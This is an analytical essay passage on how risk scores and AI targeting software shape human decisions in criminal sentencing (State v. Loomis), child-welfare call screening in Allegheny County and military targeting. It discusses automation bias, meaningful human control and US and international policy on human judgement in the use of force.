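The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to write the principle into law in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, which rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to prison.

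Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process. The company kept its method secret, so he couldn't challenge how it had weighed the facts. He also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, but the scores described groups of people like him. The court replied that he could check the facts used in the assessment because they came from his own answers and public records. He could therefore correct errors in those facts, but he still couldn't dispute how much weight the software gave them.

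The court upheld the sentence and set limits on future use of the scores. Judges may consider them, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report must warn them about the tool's weaknesses, including its secrecy and concerns that it overrates the risk of minority offenders.

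It is hard to check whether a judge has obeyed these limits. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, but people are poor at identifying what influenced them. A judge can also easily find other reasons for a sentence. A long criminal record, for example, raises the score and justifies a severe sentence by itself, so a judge who relied on the score could write the same explanation as one who ignored it.

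In Virginia, for every 100 offenders near the cut-off, about six more were locked up if they narrowly missed a diversion recommendation than if they narrowly qualified for one. The recommendation changed the outcome for at least those six, but nobody can tell which offenders they were. Researchers can detect that a score determined some sentences in a large group, but a defendant has to prove that it determined his own. The European test in the SCHUFA case, whether a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score, is just as hard to apply to one person.

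A court could make the score's influence easier to see by asking the judge to record a provisional sentence before opening the score. If the final sentence were longer, she would have to explain why, and the defendant would have something specific to appeal. The record would still not show any earlier influence, such as on the plea a prosecutor offered.

### Screening calls about children

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The score is based on an estimate of how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years, which the tool makes from county records about the people named in the report, including earlier child welfare cases and time in jail.

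For most calls, the score informs the screener without recommending a decision. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to stop it. A later version also recommends against investigating some low-scoring calls. The score doesn't determine whether the child stays at home, but an investigation is a serious intrusion and usually has to come before a removal. Families have little chance to object. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the county did not let them or their lawyers see the scores.

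The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which is also the county's decision. A child whom nobody investigates may suffer abuse without being removed, and a family that officials watch closely has more chances to lose a child. This is the selective-outcome problem again, but here the missing information affects what the tool learns as well as how researchers test it.

For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores, which provided a natural test of whether screeners follow bad scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had seen and done. The tool did influence screeners, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

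Screeners had a good chance of noticing such errors because they heard the allegation and could look up the family's records themselves. The pathologists who saw a wrong tumour-cell figure could examine the image, but had no separate source of information. The study of screeners counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, so it shows that screeners resisted a malfunction but provides less evidence about whether they catch the mistakes of a tool that is working as designed.

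A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022), examined four years of decisions made with the tool in use. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reported children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When screeners made the decisions, the gap was nine points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

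*Improving Human–AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022) found other reasons why screeners disagreed with the tool. They mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted removal from home within two years. They also knew details of the allegation that the tool did not use. But screeners sometimes agreed with the tool because of pressure within the organisation, so a high rate of agreement does not show that they found the scores convincing.

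*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Colorado in which child protection teams had access to a risk tool for some reports and not for others. Children suffered fewer serious injuries when the teams had the tool. This is better evidence of benefit than the Allegheny studies offer, because it measures harm to children and not just decisions. But the trial didn't test letting the tool decide alone, so it doesn't show whether the teams or the tool should make the final decision.

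### Correction or unequal treatment

There is evidence that letting people override a tool can do both good and harm. Child protection screeners in Allegheny County rejected faulty scores and narrowed a racial gap. Judges in Virginia protected young defendants, but they were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. Requiring everyone to follow the tool would prevent the harmful overrides, but also the helpful ones.

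An agency can look for unequal treatment by comparing families with the same score. Suppose that among families who score 15, screeners decline to investigate 30% of white families and 20% of Black families. The gap could reflect bias, or relevant facts the screeners knew that differed between the two groups. If new reports of harm then follow for 20% of the uninvestigated white families but only 10% of the uninvestigated Black families, screeners probably required stronger evidence of safety from Black families.

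Even this test can mislead, because neighbours and teachers may report some families more readily than others, so equal harm can produce unequal numbers of reports. And the agency can run the test only on families it left alone. When screeners override a low score and send an investigator, nobody learns how the family would have managed without one.

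## Military targeting

A commander who approves an air strike may never learn who was in the building, whereas a child protection agency can at least count later reports about the families it chose not to investigate. The site of a strike is often in enemy territory, both sides have reasons to misreport deaths, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking what the armed forces find out.

The harm is also different because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong house, whereas a court can release a defendant it wrongly detained. A family living near a suspected weapons store gains nothing from the strike, unlike a patient who accepts the risks of treatment for her own benefit, and has no chance to tell the commander that he is mistaken.

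Finally, unlike a disease, an enemy tries to fool the AI system. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that adversaries can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what the system observes. A system that did well in tests may therefore do much worse in war. If the commander relies on the same images as the system, a good decoy may fool both, leaving the commander little chance of catching the error.

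### Proposing a target and attacking one

Software that proposes targets to a commander differs from a weapon that selects and attacks them by itself. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

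Targeting software gives a commander prescriptive advice by proposing a building, vehicle or person to consider, and the commander decides what to do. The principle that a system should inform and not dictate applies directly to this software, but not to autonomous weapons, which leave no individual decision for a person to make.

ynet's *ברית מפתיעה*, an Israeli news report from September 2026, describes the line between a machine's recommendation and an order to fire as increasingly unclear when people have only seconds to respond. A commander who has no time to question a recommendation may treat it as an order, even if the rules classify it as advice.

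### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats developed the idea of meaningful human control for autonomous weapons but left its meaning vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to use in their designs. They first argue that having a human "in the loop" is not sufficient, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has neither the information nor the options to control anything important.

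They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "System" here includes the people as well as the software.

One of their examples is a method for detecting whether children are present at a target. It has to report children if they are there and none if they are not, and what happens next has to change accordingly, so being right on one occasion isn't enough. They compare this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It worked well on photographs like those it was trained on, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

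The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who was in a position to understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who fails to check his aircraft's systems before a flight may be responsible for a collision he can no longer prevent in the air. If he checked them properly but a designer had misunderstood the system, responsibility may trace back to the designer instead.

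Neither condition guarantees good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

### A list too long to judge

Suppose software gives a commander a list of 100 buildings to attack, and five of them are homes with no military use. The commander has two hours, or 72 seconds for each building. A full check takes half an hour, so he has time for four. If a target is wrong, a full check exposes the error 80% of the time.

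Let *N* be the number of proposed targets, *e* the share that are wrong, *n* the number he checks fully and *k* the share of errors that a full check exposes. If he chooses which targets to check at random and approves everything he has not found to be wrong, then on average:

wrong targets approved = *e*(*N* − *kn*)

His review leaves 0.05 × (100 − 0.8 × 4), or 4.84, of the five errors in place. He would catch more if the doubtful targets stood out, but a successful deception makes a wrong target look like a good one.

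He can refuse every item. He could approve only those he has checked, which would let through an average of 0.04 wrong targets, but he would then consider only four buildings instead of 100. If some of the others hold missiles aimed at his own side's cities, the delay in striking them may also kill people.

Several families may have moved into one of the buildings last night. If he would approve the strike either way, because the summary on his screen is a week old and he has no time to ask for more, his decision does not respond to the most important reason against striking, and so does not meet the tracking condition.

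The tracking condition could still hold if someone else in the chain responds to that reason. If an analyst spent an hour on each building that morning, and would have removed any with families inside, the commander's short look may be enough. We therefore cannot conclude much from the time spent on the final approval unless we also know what happened before it.

Whose earlier choice responsibility traces back to depends on who set the pace of targeting. If the commander accepted the list and the deadline knowing that he could not judge the targets, his responsibility traces back to that choice, as a drunk driver's does to her drinking. If his superiors imposed the pace and never told him how often the software was wrong, responsibility may trace back to them. Responsibility cannot be traced this way if nobody involved understood the system well enough to foresee the errors.

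He is also approving a value judgement. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to its military advantage. If the software has already ranked the targets by its own weighting of harm and advantage, a quick approval may not be attributable to him, because it reflects that weighting more than his own priorities. Identifying targets more accurately would not solve this problem.

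### The Patriot losses

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The system had sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

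The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. Designers had made the Patriot largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, but in this war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

Those two figures show how an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles and mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its 13 alarms would concern friendly aircraft. A crew who knew this would have had good reason to hesitate, but they might have died if the missile was real. The automatic systems that protect aircraft and reactors show that acting within seconds without a human check can be justified.

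Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can erode a user's meaningful control of a system. Their case studies include Army and Navy air defence incidents. The Tornado case is only partly an example of automation bias because the Patriot crew, unlike the Allegheny County call screeners, had little other evidence that could have shown the system to be wrong.

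People also make fatal errors when the system is right. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending. More human control over that decision would have helped only if the crew had read the display correctly.

### Automation bias in a security task

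Accidents show that people can rely too much on a system, but not how often they do. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, using an identification task set in a national security context. Participants could receive help from a human or an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they said the helper was.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the aid's competence was described also affected reliance on the AI.

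In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new AI curriculum for national security personnel. If the pattern in the experiment holds for them, a short introductory course could lead people who are too suspicious of AI to trust it too much. The trial in Pakistan also suggests this risk, since bad advice misled physicians after 20 hours of training.

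But the experiment did not test that. Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people a background in AI at random, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, whereas serving officers have professional training, know that an enemy may be deceiving them and answer to a chain of command, all of which could make them more or less willing to reject advice. A direct test would give officers realistic lists containing known errors, vary the length of the list and the time allowed, and count how many errors they approved.

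### Press accounts and official replies

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the most detailed account of such a list. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine's sources put the system's error rate at about 10%.

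The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

The two sides disagree about what the software did and how carefully people checked it. If the magazine's figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though being marked did not necessarily mean being attacked. The independent checks the army describes would do much to meet the tracking condition, if its account is accurate. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's secret records.

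Israel also uses a system called the Gospel to process intelligence and build a stock of targets, according to ynet. The same report states that the Pentagon used advanced models to identify almost 1,000 targets in operations against Iran, and that officials described both countries' systems as decision support.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a commentary on the 2026 war with Iran, reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

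That is one strike every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to judge each target, because many can review targets at once and planners may have chosen some of them long before the war.

In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official replied that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the press accounts, in which people approve what software proposes. The statement does not cover how much time and information those people had, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would want to know.

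### Whether better information protects civilians

People also attack the wrong targets without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a firefight his US Army Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009, and still argues for human judgement. Supporters of AI see such mistakes as a reason to use it. The White House claims that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Faster analysis could plausibly reduce that harm by giving commanders more recent information about who is in a building.

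A lower error rate does not guarantee less harm, because the same technology lets armed forces attack more targets. If better software halves the share of wrong proposals but produces five times as many proposals, the number of wrong proposals rises two and a half times, while the commander still has time for four full checks.

| | Older software | Newer software |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed targets | 20 | 100 |
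| Share that are wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong targets approved, on average | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The newer software is more accurate, but the commander approves nearly three times as many wrong targets. Total harm to civilians could still fall if the extra 80 strikes end the war sooner or replace heavy shelling of whole districts, but it probably rises if they only add to the attacks that would have happened anyway. Anyone who claims that AI makes targeting more precise therefore needs to give figures for both the error rate and the number of attacks.

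AI could help civilians more directly by looking for reasons not to attack. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sources, such as Google Maps, that would flag anomalies for a person to review. The report also mentions a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon is investigating the strike, which the report does not attribute to AI.

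Checking a human's proposed target in this way resembles how the Kenyan clinics' tool comments on a clinician's plan. A false warning would usually waste time, whereas a mistake could kill a family if the AI proposed the targets itself. But commanders might come to treat no warning as proof that a building is safe to attack. An enemy could also exploit the checks by placing weapons beside schools, so a person would still have to interpret the warnings.

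### Policy on human judgement

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the laws of war impose duties on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. It accepts that software which collects and analyses information could help people make better decisions and reduce the risk to civilians. But it wants human judgement preserved in any decision with serious consequences for people's lives, and warns that relying too much on software could make those decisions worse. Its position is therefore close to the principle that AI should inform judgement without directing it, and rests on legal and ethical grounds as well as accuracy.

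US policy uses a looser standard. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires that these systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack. It also applies only to weapon systems, so software that merely proposes targets appears to fall outside it.

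NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, so the 2023 wording may not be final. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. NSPM-11 also holds commanders accountable, but that clause covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not the choice of targets.

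The military's targeting doctrine addresses the software more directly. According to NDTV, the Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. The new text warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also envisages a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." In the sepsis example, the equivalent would be replacing a recommended treatment with a default order.

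Congress may add a legal requirement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment." This would extend the standard to planning software, but the bill does not define the phrase, so commanders could claim to meet the requirement whether they spend 72 seconds or an hour on each target.

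The US and Russian delegations weakened draft UN rules for autonomous weapons, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report from September 2026. They had negotiators remove a requirement that a person verify any target identified by AI before a strike, as well as requirements that the systems operate predictably and reliably. It was unclear at the time whether other countries would accept the new draft.

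The Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines for responsible AI. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But without such monitoring, a commander has no sound estimate of how many targets on a list are wrong.
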